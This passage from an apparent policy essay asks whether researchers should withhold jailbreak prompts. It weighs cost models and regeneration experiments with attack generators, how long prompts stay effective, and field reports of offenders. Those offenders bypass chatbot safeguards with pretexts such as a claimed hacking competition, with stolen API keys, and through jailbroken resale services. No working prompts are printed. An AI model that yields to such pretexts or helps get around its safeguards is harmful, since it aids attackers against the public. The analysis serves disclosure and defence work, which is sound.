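On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. Software flaws usually have good fixes that spread easily, since a patch can remove the flaw completely and reach most users over the internet. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that explained how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, one building at a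 time.

They conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak exploits a model, and the developer of a hosted model can change it centrally, much as a software company can update its software. Open-weight models are closer to the master-key case because other people hold the copies.

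The cost model still applies when many different prompts work equally well, but its results change. An attacker has almost no chance of finding the exact withheld prompt, and doesn't need to, because any working prompt will do. So people who can run the generator would gain little if the withheld prompts were published.

Defenders may gain little too, because blocking one prompt leaves the others. Suppose 10,000 equally good prompts exist, and the developer blocks 100 of them after publication. The average search at p = 0.02 then takes 50.5 attempts instead of 50. If training on those 100 also makes the model refuse half of the rest, the search takes about 100 attempts, which is twice as many but still few for an automated tool.

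A copier needs only one prompt that works, while a defender has to deal with the whole set. Publishing the prompts is therefore likely to help copiers more than defenders, unless training on them also protects against unpublished prompts. If copiers cause enough of the harm, the case for withholding is stronger than its small effect on skilled attackers suggests.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common defence of publication, that similar work is already public or soon will be. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They would exclude the Munich group's argument that IHO adds only marginal risk, because every group could say the same while the stock of public attacks keeps growing.

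Their rule of ignoring existing alternatives is more sensible for setting a norm than for measuring an effect. Posting a prompt does no extra harm if it adds nothing to what people can already copy, whatever the rest of the field does, so the cost model has to count those alternatives. A conference has better grounds to ignore them when deciding what all its authors should release.

### Kerckhoffs's principle when many keys fit

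People who oppose secrecy in security often appeal to a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals the system. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public. Petitcolas also gives a more general reading, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

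The rule that a method can be public as long as its key stays secret fits a published attack generator poorly, because the withheld prompts can be much easier to guess than a cryptographic key. A modern 128-bit key is one of about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, so guessing it is hopeless. If one generated prompt in 50 works, a single try with the generator is more likely to succeed than a single guess at the code of a two-digit combination lock.

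The prompts also can't be replaced as easily as a key. Someone whose key leaks can choose a new one and make the old one useless, but researchers whose withheld prompts leak have to rely on the model's developer to block them.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that secrecy works best against a first attack, such as when soldiers approach a minefield without a map. It works far less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt, as with firewalls and mass-market software. An attack generator probes in this way, so withholding the prompts it finds gives weak protection. Account bans make each probe harder on a commercial service, so secrecy keeps some value there.

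Kerckhoffs's principle applies better to the safeguards than to the prompts. A developer should design the safeguards assuming that attackers have the generator and whatever prompts it can find. The principle doesn't oblige researchers to publish either one, since assuming that attackers know something is different from telling them. But a developer shouldn't count a research group's decision to withhold its prompts as part of the model's protection.

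## Experiments on regenerating withheld prompts

The cost model requires a value for p, the share of generated prompts that work, and an estimate of a generator's setup time. The ideal experiment would give an outsider a published generator and compare the resulting prompts with the withheld ones. Three projects from 2026 come fairly close, though none of the experiments below does exactly this. One group tested its own generator on requests not used to train it, and two others had AI rebuild attacks from the papers that describe them.

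### IHO on new requests

IHO is the most useful case because the Munich group published the trained generator and withheld the prompts. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the group used 100 harmful requests, six from each category for training and four for testing. It did not use the 40 test requests to train the generator or choose settings. The table gives success rates on those 40, with 512 attempts per request.

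| Target model | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO | IHO, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a detector | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 17% | 72% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers and a detector | 10% | 57% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% | 53% |
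| A Llama model with continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% | 53% |

A different group published Jailbreak-R1, a trained generator, in 2025. Limbach and colleagues ran the public version, so its results show what outsiders got from someone else's generator. It did nearly as well as IHO on the undefended Qwen models but poorly against Circuit Breakers. A published generator may therefore be of little use against a well-defended model until someone releases a better generator.

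IHO generally did as well on the 40 new test requests as on the ones it had trained on, and often better. The group attributes part of the difference to the new requests being slightly easier, since other attacks also scored higher on them.

Most of the success came early. IHO got close to its final success rate within about 100 attempts per request, and needed only 11 to reach a rate of 30%, compared with 71 for Jailbreak-R1. For the untrained model behind IHO, a complete attempt, including the target's answer and the judge's score, took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on one data-centre processor. At that speed, 100 attempts take about two minutes, and all 40 requests take less than an hour and a half. (The group measured this on small target models, with many attempts running in parallel.)

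### A commercial model as the target

For its commercial test, the group attacked GLM-5.3-Flash through the API of its developer, Z.ai, which runs an undisclosed detector alongside the model. Each attack had 128 attempts per request. According to the automated judge, an IHO generator trained on the open-weight Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests, and one trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0%. The untrained model succeeded on 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%.

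Surprisingly, training on a different model worked better. Limbach and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model complied more often early on, which gave the generator more successes to learn from. But on 40 requests the results would be 37 and 34 successes, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The Qwen result matters more for regeneration than the GLM one. Training a generator takes at least 15,360 attempts against the target, which a commercial provider could easily notice. An attacker can avoid being noticed by training against a private copy of an open-weight model, or skip training by using a suitable published checkpoint.

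The group found that attacks transfer less well when the source and target models differ greatly in robustness. Generators trained on weakly protected models did badly against strongly protected ones, and those trained on strongly protected models also lost some success against weakly protected ones. GLM-5.3-Flash was apparently similar enough to Qwen for the attack to transfer, so the 92.5% is probably weak evidence of how the attack would do against a service with much stronger safeguards.

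### How many of the successes are real

IHO is trained on the scores of one automated judge, so it could learn to raise those scores without getting more harmful answers. The table's last column uses a second judge that was not used in training. Under that judge, IHO still matches or beats the untrained model on every target, but its lead is sometimes much smaller. Against Circuit Breakers, training raised the success rate from 25% to 72% under the first judge, but from 50% to 60% under the second. Some of IHO's advantage there may come from fitting the first judge.

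The group also had one of its members label samples of the answers that the judge had flagged as harmful. It then estimated a corrected success rate. If a share h of flagged answers is really harmful, and a request has K flagged answers, the chance that at least one is really harmful is

1 − (1 − h)^K

The corrected rate is the average of this over all requests. The group plots the corrected rates without giving the numbers. It reports that the corrected rates are lower than the judge's, especially for Circuit Breakers, but that IHO's success against GLM remains high and well above the untrained model's.

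The correction can still overestimate the success rate. Suppose 30% of flagged answers are really harmful and every request has ten flagged answers. The formula then gives a success rate of 97%, but if all the harmful answers belong to 30% of the requests, the true rate is 30%. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's accuracy may vary between requests and that its errors may be correlated. They also point out a smaller bias in the other direction, which comes from estimating h on a sample.

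The finding that automated judges can overstate success by up to 213% comes from the untrained model's attack on Circuit Breakers, not from IHO. That attack's success rate was 36.7% according to the judge and 11.7% according to human labels. This was the largest overstatement, so dividing all the other results by three would be wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a larger check, in which people labelled 6,642 answers from four open-weight models that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of the answers harmless. Other automated judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. The sample makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because it leaves out the obvious refusals that they would get right. The study also used a lower threshold than the IHO experiments, 0.5 instead of 0.8. Still, people who regenerate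 prompts with an automated judge will probably have to discard many of the answers it counts as successes.

### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

If researchers withhold the code too, an outsider has to rebuild the generator. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested whether AI agents could do this for 30 published attacks. The agents took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, with no manual programming. They could also read existing code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the papers' text for the other 8.

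On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the original papers reported. That average overstates how closely the copies matched the originals, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The procedure also slightly favours high results, because the agents got another try when an attack fell more than 10 points short but not when it overshot.

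The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone had success rates about 4.5 percentage points below the published ones on average. They still succeeded on about 86% of requests, but all the tests were against GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are old models.

A separate comparison is more informative about withholding code. The team took five attacks with public code and had the agents rebuild each one with and without that code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Access to the code raised the success rate by about 5 to 49 percentage points, with the largest gains for attacks with a lot of supporting machinery. The team chose some of these attacks because their rebuilt versions had improved most on the published results, so the average gain of 20 points may not be typical.

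For attacks like these, withholding the code as well as the prompts would delay a reader with AI agents by perhaps half an hour and make their results somewhat less reliable. In the cost model's invented example, building a private generator takes two weeks. If it really takes closer to an hour, keeping the code private stops few people who can spare a working day. Withholding the prompts is already enough to stop people who will only copy a prompt.

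IHO might be harder to rebuild. *Jailbreak Foundry* covers attacks that, like IHO, need little or no access to the target's internals, but it doesn't test whether agents could reproduce a long training run and get an equally good generator. Training raised IHO's result on GLM from 27.5% to 85% or more. Withholding the checkpoints would therefore probably have given more protection than withholding the code, at least against people without the hardware to train their own.

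### Newer results from *Paper2Skill*

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse published attacks without writing a separate program for each paper. Its system turns a paper into a package of instructions that an AI model follows to write attack prompts for a particular request.

Preparing a package took about 33,000 tokens on average (tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge), compared with 3.86 million per attack for *Jailbreak Foundry*. Writing the prompts for each test took about another 70,000 tokens, which makes the difference smaller. Someone who wants one prompt would still need only about 100,000 tokens in total if the first attempt works, or about 50 cents' worth at an illustrative price of $5 per million.

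Wu and colleagues compared six of the rebuilt attacks with their original papers. The average success rates were almost identical, at 72.65% and 72.86%, but individual attacks ranged from 34 points below the published figure to 37.5 points above it. The close averages don't mean that the copies were faithful, because each attack was run only once and success was judged differently across the studies.

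The team also tested packages from 30 papers on more recent models, with 4,800 tests per model.

| Target model | Tests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-pro | 90.56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.44% |

These rates aren't comparable with IHO's, because each test used one prepared prompt or conversation, while IHO had hundreds of attempts at each request. An attacker who could try all 30 methods would probably succeed more often than the table shows. But the rates may also overstate success, because the judge was a general safety classifier, and an answer can be unsafe without giving the attacker what they asked for.

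One of the 30 papers was *ContextualJailbreak*, which shared its most successful templates only with the affected AI companies. Testing it was the closest any of these projects came to regenerating a specific set of withheld prompts. But the table pools the results for all 30 papers, so it doesn't show how well the substitute prompts for *ContextualJailbreak* worked, and Wu and colleagues did not compare them with the withheld templates.

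Another of their experiments suggests that leaving details out of a paper might not help much either. Using nine papers and GPT-4o as the target, they varied how much of each paper the system could read. 61% of tests succeeded when it read excerpts from the beginning, middle and end, and 32% succeeded when it read only a single paragraph of background. Evidently, either the model writing the prompts contributed a good deal itself or GPT-4o was easy to attack. A test with no paper would have helped to separate the paper's contribution from the model's.

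### Unskilled users, stronger models and severity

Researchers ran all of these experiments. They had suitable hardware or a budget for commercial models, and they had built the test software or already knew how to use it. None of the experiments measured how long a novice would take. The 28.2 minutes for *Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't include the time needed to get the system working. An unskilled user with a good AI coding assistant might get it working in an afternoon or give up after ten minutes, and the experiments don't show which is more common.

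AI assistance also depends on the provider's cooperation. *Jailbreak Foundry* used commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to plan, write and check the attack code, and Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to write the attack prompts. Refusals evidently did not stop either project. But OpenAI suspended the Munich group's account despite its research access grant, and someone without a grant would probably be treated no better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to suspensions.

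The suspensions also skew the evidence. Researchers can most easily finish large experiments on open-weight models and on services that tolerate the traffic, so they have the least data on the services that enforce their rules most strictly. The IHO group, for example, has no success rates for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Paper2Skill* suggests that regeneration is much harder against some commercial models, but it comes from rebuilt attacks with one try each rather than a trained generator with 128 tries.

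Averages over many attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker who can rebuild several attacks needs only one that works. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the 30 attacks succeeded on an average of 29.5% of requests to GPT-5.1, but the best one succeeded on 94%. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average was 9% and the best result was 82%.

Prices would be easier to compare than success rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model and type of harm. The estimate depends on the price of a query, how common working prompts are, and how many tests it takes to confirm that a prompt works reliably. Confirming reliability is expensive, but someone who copies a prompt with a known success rate can skip it. The method assumes an attacker who already has a pool of candidate prompts and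 tests them efficiently, so its estimates apply better to skilled attackers than to novices.

The experiments provide the least evidence on whether regenerated prompts are as harmful as the withheld ones. IHO's results depend heavily on how harmful an answer must be to count as a success. Against the Llama model with latent adversarial training, it succeeded on all 40 test requests at a threshold of 0.5 but on only 45% at 0.8. If researchers withhold their highest-scoring prompts, a quick search may well produce milder ones. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't resolve this, because the labellers assessed whether the model complied and counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice.

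Jailbreaking can also make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning. The losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. Opus 4.6's small loss makes it less likely that regenerated prompts are harmless merely because they are clumsy, at least on the strongest models. But the study didn't compare regenerated prompts with withheld ones.

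Authors who hold a withheld set could make that comparison themselves. They could ask an outside team to regenerate prompts for the same requests, run both sets on the same models, and have subject experts grade the answers without knowing which set produced them. They would need to publish only the scores.

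## Tests of how long a known prompt keeps working

The regeneration experiments measure the cost of finding a new jailbreak prompt. The cost model also needs an estimate of how long a posted prompt keeps working, because if developers block posted prompts within days, withholding them prevents little copying. Once a developer has blocked a prompt, researchers have little reason to keep it secret.

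Each published test checks prompts at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell from the results how long a prompt keeps working. If an old prompt still works, its lifetime is at least its age. If it fails, a developer may have blocked it, or it may never have worked on that model.

### The suffixes of 2023

GCG, the older public generator whose prompts JailbreakBench includes, was also an early case of partial withholding. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used it to find suffixes, strings of characters that a user adds to the end of a harmful request. They searched on open-weight models and then tried the suffixes on commercial ones. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

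The team released the code and avoided quoting full prompts in the paper's text. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers revealed some suffixes and held back others to prevent widespread misuse. The article also printed one of the suffixes, giving the suffix a far larger audience than the paper had.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic heard about the methods only a few days before publication. Zou and colleagues expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result, and Metz wrote that the companies could block the specific suffixes. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Metz identified a suffix that a company blocked. In their statements to the newspaper, the companies spoke only about making their models more robust in general.

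Blocking a known string is easy, but the search that found it can find many others. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time. The companies couldn't stop the search, because it ran on open-weight models outside their control.

A more recent result suggests that old attack prompts do stop working over time. The cloud company Ubicloud tested four 2026 models on JailbreakBench's GCG and PAIR attacks and reported the scores in an undated blog post. Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 100 out of 100, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5, with higher scores apparently meaning more resistance. This is a vendor's test on a subset of the benchmark. Someone who copied those prompts today would mostly fail, but the test doesn't show whether developers blocked the prompts or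 the prompts never transferred to these models.

### A public prompt that outlived its model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse against a newer prompt. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, gave the model high-risk requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every request when no attack was used. FAR.AI then repeated the requests with three attacks through DeepSeek's commercial service.

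One attack was a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on every request. DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025 and FAR.AI published the test in May 2026, so the prompt was only months old. But it still worked after a change of model, which is when a developer has the best opportunity to train a weakness away.

DeepSeek could also have blocked the prompt on its own service by adding a filter, without retraining the model. The usual point that nobody can patch copies of open-weight models doesn't explain why the prompt still worked on DeepSeek's service. Either the company didn't know about a jailbreak circulating in public or it didn't act on it.

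Struppek and colleagues estimated that using the public jailbreak took about 15 minutes. Their other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded on 99.6% of requests. Copying therefore saved only about half an hour over writing a new prompt, at least for people who test safeguards for a living. A novice might need much longer. The team doesn't report how many requests it used or how it judged the answers, so the success rates may not be accurate to a decimal place, but only enormous errors in judging would change the conclusion.

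Six months later, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the same short piece of text was used each time (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

The Kimi result shows how widely one text can be reused across requests, not how long it keeps working. It does bear on how long a family of attacks keeps working, because Struppek and colleagues had already used the same general approach on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. If developers don't block a family of attacks, a universal jailbreak from that family may also work on the next model.

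### Why MLCommons found a much smaller effect

The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, seems to contradict these results. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. They sent each request once in plain form and again after rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques, and analysed the results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe answers was on average 7.57 percentage points higher for the rewritten requests.

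| Target | Attack | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One public jailbreak | 0% | 100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | One reusable text | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% |
| Eight open-weight models | Average of 11 known attacks | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, gave unsafe answers less often under attack than in response to plain requests. In the three smallest models, the share of unsafe answers rose under attack by about 21 percentage points on average. That implies almost no average change across the five large models.

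The main reason for the clash is probably that MLCommons averages over attacks, while FAR.AI reports individual attacks that worked. If one of the 11 attacks succeeded every time and the other ten always failed, the average would be 9%, which is below the panel's 11.08% for plain requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore look no worse under attack even if one known prompt defeated it completely. *Jailbreak Foundry* found the same kind of gap between its average and best attacks. (MLCommons keeps each model's results by type of attack private, so outsiders can't check this explanation.)

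The MLCommons attacks were also older and less closely matched to their targets. Maple and colleagues chose each attack's settings by trying them on three earlier models, and note that some attacks are several years old. The public DeepSeek jailbreak was written for that model's direct predecessor. Prompts may well last longer within one company's line of models, which share data and training methods, than across the industry.

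The attacker's level of access explains part of the difference. MLCommons lets the attacker control only a single user message. The Kimi attack and two of the three DeepSeek attacks needed more control over the model's input, which some services don't offer. But the public DeepSeek jailbreak needed only the user's message.

The requests differed as well. MLCommons covers harms such as defamation and copyright infringement. It kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely when asked plainly, which guarantees some failures before any attack begins. For indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to FAR.AI's tests, unsafe answers rose from 3.65% (only seven of 192) to 17.85%.

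The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones when checked against human labels. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error in the main results is unknown.

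Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for why some models improved under attack. The model may not understand a disguised request, the judge may not understand a disguised answer, or the model may recognise a familiar jailbreak and refuse because of its form. Only the last would mean that developers had made known prompts stop working sooner, and the data can't separate it from the others.

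The benchmark's two releases do not establish a trend, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between them. Attacks raised unsafe answers by 19.8 points in the earlier release, and the average for the three smallest models in the later one is still close to that figure.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

Developers can do better than blocking one string at a time. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender who has seen a single successful prompt can block others like it. In their best method, a language model uses the example to write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The defender then trains an input filter, which checks each prompt before the chatbot answers, to tell these imitations from harmless queries.

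The team tested this on six attack strategies and three chatbots, each behind a filter. Given one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of fresh attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% still succeeded when the team trained the filter on the bare examples, compared with about 1.3% when it added all the imitations. Refusals of harmless queries hardly rose.

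These numbers measure a defence against prompts from a fixed test set. Peng and colleagues didn't let an attack generator search again after each update, and they warn that attackers who know about the defence may design attacks to evade it. IHO, which trained against a model with a detector in place, still succeeded on about two-thirds of requests. The filters differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but a filter that stops copied prompts and close variants may be much less effective against someone running the generator.

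The method also depends on the developer finding out about a successful jailbreak soon enough to matter. Peng and colleagues add that the method may not be enough on its own when a single answer can cause serious harm.

As of 2026, the evidence that companies can fix known jailbreaks in practice consists mostly of statements by people who report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They reject Google's position that such fixes require long-term work, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI and both want companies to accept more reports, so they have a stake in the answer. They also call for public figures on how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, which would largely answer how long a known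 prompt keeps working.

But the same article reports that Gleave's research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all by combining simple public techniques. A filter trained on one example would have to cover many combinations that nobody has reported yet.

The other two models were much harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost of reliably breaking the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. A posted prompt for either of these two models would save a copier a lot of money, but it might not work for long, since a developer that invests this much in safeguards probably also reacts quickly.

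### Repair when developers lack the prompts, or lack control of the copies

Withholding a prompt from the public can give the developer time to fix the weakness, but that time is wasted if the developer doesn't receive the prompt either. If one example is enough to train a filter against most of an attack family, a research group can help considerably by sending each affected company a handful of prompts. The *ContextualJailbreak* team did this, while Owiredu-Ashley left the companies to find examples for themselves.

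A developer can run a public generator itself, but it first has to notice the paper, set up the tool and pay for the search. Meanwhile, anyone else who runs the generator has working prompts. Companies whose models the researchers never tested are even less likely to check, although a prompt may also work on their models.

Sending the prompts to a developer doesn't guarantee a fix. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The DeepSeek jailbreak was public, so no one needed to report it, but it still worked on the next model.

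Even a developer of an open-weight model that acts quickly and willingly can protect only its own service and its future releases. The filter that Peng and colleagues trained is a separate program that runs in front of the chatbot. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can install such a filter, but someone running a private copy can leave it out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how little time there may be for a fix. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and FAR.AI published its test on 9 November. If Moonshot kept to its date, the first copies were released before the results, so no fix made in response could reach them.

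Moonshot did take one precaution that doesn't depend on refusals. Before release, it reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but can't give it a skill it lacks, so every released copy has this protection. Further training by a user might restore some of the skill.

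FAR.AI's policy reflects the difference between hosted and open-weight models. Struppek and colleagues write that it tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. A research group can withhold its prompts for a hosted model until the developer has installed a fix. There is no such date for an open-weight model, so the reason for secrecy weakens only as people switch to other models.

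## Field reports on how people who misuse AI models get their prompts

AI companies provide the best evidence on how many people would copy a jailbreak prompt but not produce one, because they can read what their banned users typed.

### Copied prompts that failed

In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group examined how government-backed hackers and propaganda campaigns used the web version of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The hackers came from more than 20 countries. In a "handful" of cases, they pasted in a jailbreak prompt that was already public and changed only the final instruction, for example to ask for malware. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again. All of these attempts failed.

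One hacking group used a public prompt to ask for coding help. Gemini wrote some harmless code but refused to write the same code in another programming language. The group then tried a different public prompt to get a tool to flood websites with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

This is clear evidence of copying, though by a surprising group. Hackers working for a government should be among the most persistent users in the cost model, yet this group gave up very quickly. Perhaps it didn't need Gemini's help, since tools for flooding websites are easy to find elsewhere. If so, how long people will spend on a jailbreak depends on what the answer is worth to them, as well as on their general skill or determination.

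The failures also suggest that a better prompt might have helped these hackers, and a research group's withheld set may contain one. But there were only a handful of cases across many groups. The groups mostly used Gemini for research, debugging and translation, which rarely require a jailbreak.

### Pretexts written by hand

Ten months later, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described hackers who wrote their own prompts. A group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had broken into, and Gemini refused. When the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, Gemini helped. The group then used the same story for other requests, including help with phishing. The report also describes an Iranian state group that posed as a student.

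The Chinese group found a reusable jailbreak by hand after one refusal, which is less work than installing an attack generator. Withholding a research group's prompts makes little difference to offenders like them.

The story was plausible because people in hacking competitions do ask such questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same prompts would be harmless coming from a real contestant. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason to make a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak prompt for that purpose may be more useful to someone who can only copy other people's prompts.

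Google says it strengthened Gemini after these cases, but hackers kept inventing stories. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Chinese state hackers posing as security researchers. In the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), another group told Gemini to act as a security expert. The May edition also says that attackers had not made a breakthrough in getting past the core safeguards of leading models. (The apparent move from copying to writing may not be a real trend, because Google chooses which cases to describe.)

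Sometimes an offender can get past a model's objection just by renaming what it objected to. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Russian propaganda worker in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the worker gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants, and the worker switched to claims from anonymous sources.

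### Stolen access and jailbroken services

Many offenders put their effort into getting access to a model. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, which let a program use a model and charge the owner's account. A thief can sell a key, run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's name. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* reports that Google found criminals buying stolen credentials for the same purpose.

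A stolen key doesn't make a model less likely to refuse, but it makes bans less effective, because the company closes someone else's account. Other hackers create accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Chinese groups were using public software from GitHub to register accounts automatically or to pool them. Someone with a supply of stolen or automatically created accounts would lose much less time to bans than was assumed in the cost model. OpenAI's suspension of the Munich researchers is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble a ban causes a criminal.

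People can also pay someone else to bypass the safeguards. Xanthorox, a service sold on criminal forums, was advertised as a private AI built for hacking, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google uses it as an example of services that rely on jailbroken commercial models, but doesn't say where the service got its jailbreak prompts.

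Services like this are a problem for the cost model, which treats each offender separately. A seller who can regenerate prompts can serve hundreds of customers who would never run a generator themselves. These customers need only buy a subscription, and some may not even need that, since Google Threat Intelligence Group found that many developers of criminal AI tools offer a free version with advertisements. To be effective, withholding prompts would have to stop the seller, who is probably more skilled than the customers and has a financial reason to keep trying.

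Buying carries risks too, though. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details. A service with many customers is also easier for the AI company to target. Google disabled the Xanthorox accounts and projects it identified, which presumably disrupted the service for customers who didn't know how to replace it.

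### Forums where people share prompts

Forum figures give a better idea of how many people might copy prompts. Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, report that one Reddit forum for jailbreaking Claude has 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week. That is 250 visitors per contribution, so most visitors evidently read without posting.

Visitors who read a jailbreak prompt may not copy it, and those who do may not go on to cause serious harm. Some probably want pornography, which the creator of one popular prompt advertises alongside malware and instructions for making weapons. The paper is a close reading of that prompt and gives the forum figures only as background. We can't tell from them what share of visitors are dangerous, but if even one in a thousand were, that would be 37 people a week on one forum.

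The forum also shows that the public supply of prompts doesn't depend on academics. Ackles and Whitson list hobbyists among the main producers and distributors of jailbreak prompts. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now", succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it first appeared. The creator of the newer prompt says older ones like "Do Anything Now" did not work on Claude. The same person has since published a different approach for Claude Opus 5.5.

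If a hobbyist keeps a free prompt up to date for the model an offender wants to use, a research group prevents very little by withholding another. But the evidence that the hobbyist's prompt works comes mainly from the hobbyist's own demonstrations. The hackers Google described also copied public prompts, and those failed. If most public prompts are that bad, a research group's tested prompts would be noticeably better.

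### Boko Haram and the Russian cybercriminals

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for better ways to report jailbreaks, they mentioned two groups that had reportedly used them. The better documented is Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions of the movement set up AI units, and ISIS trained Boko Haram commanders to get around safeguards.

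Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts among the methods interviewees described. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that users had got around "some safeguards" and that their uses included planning attacks and designing explosive devices.

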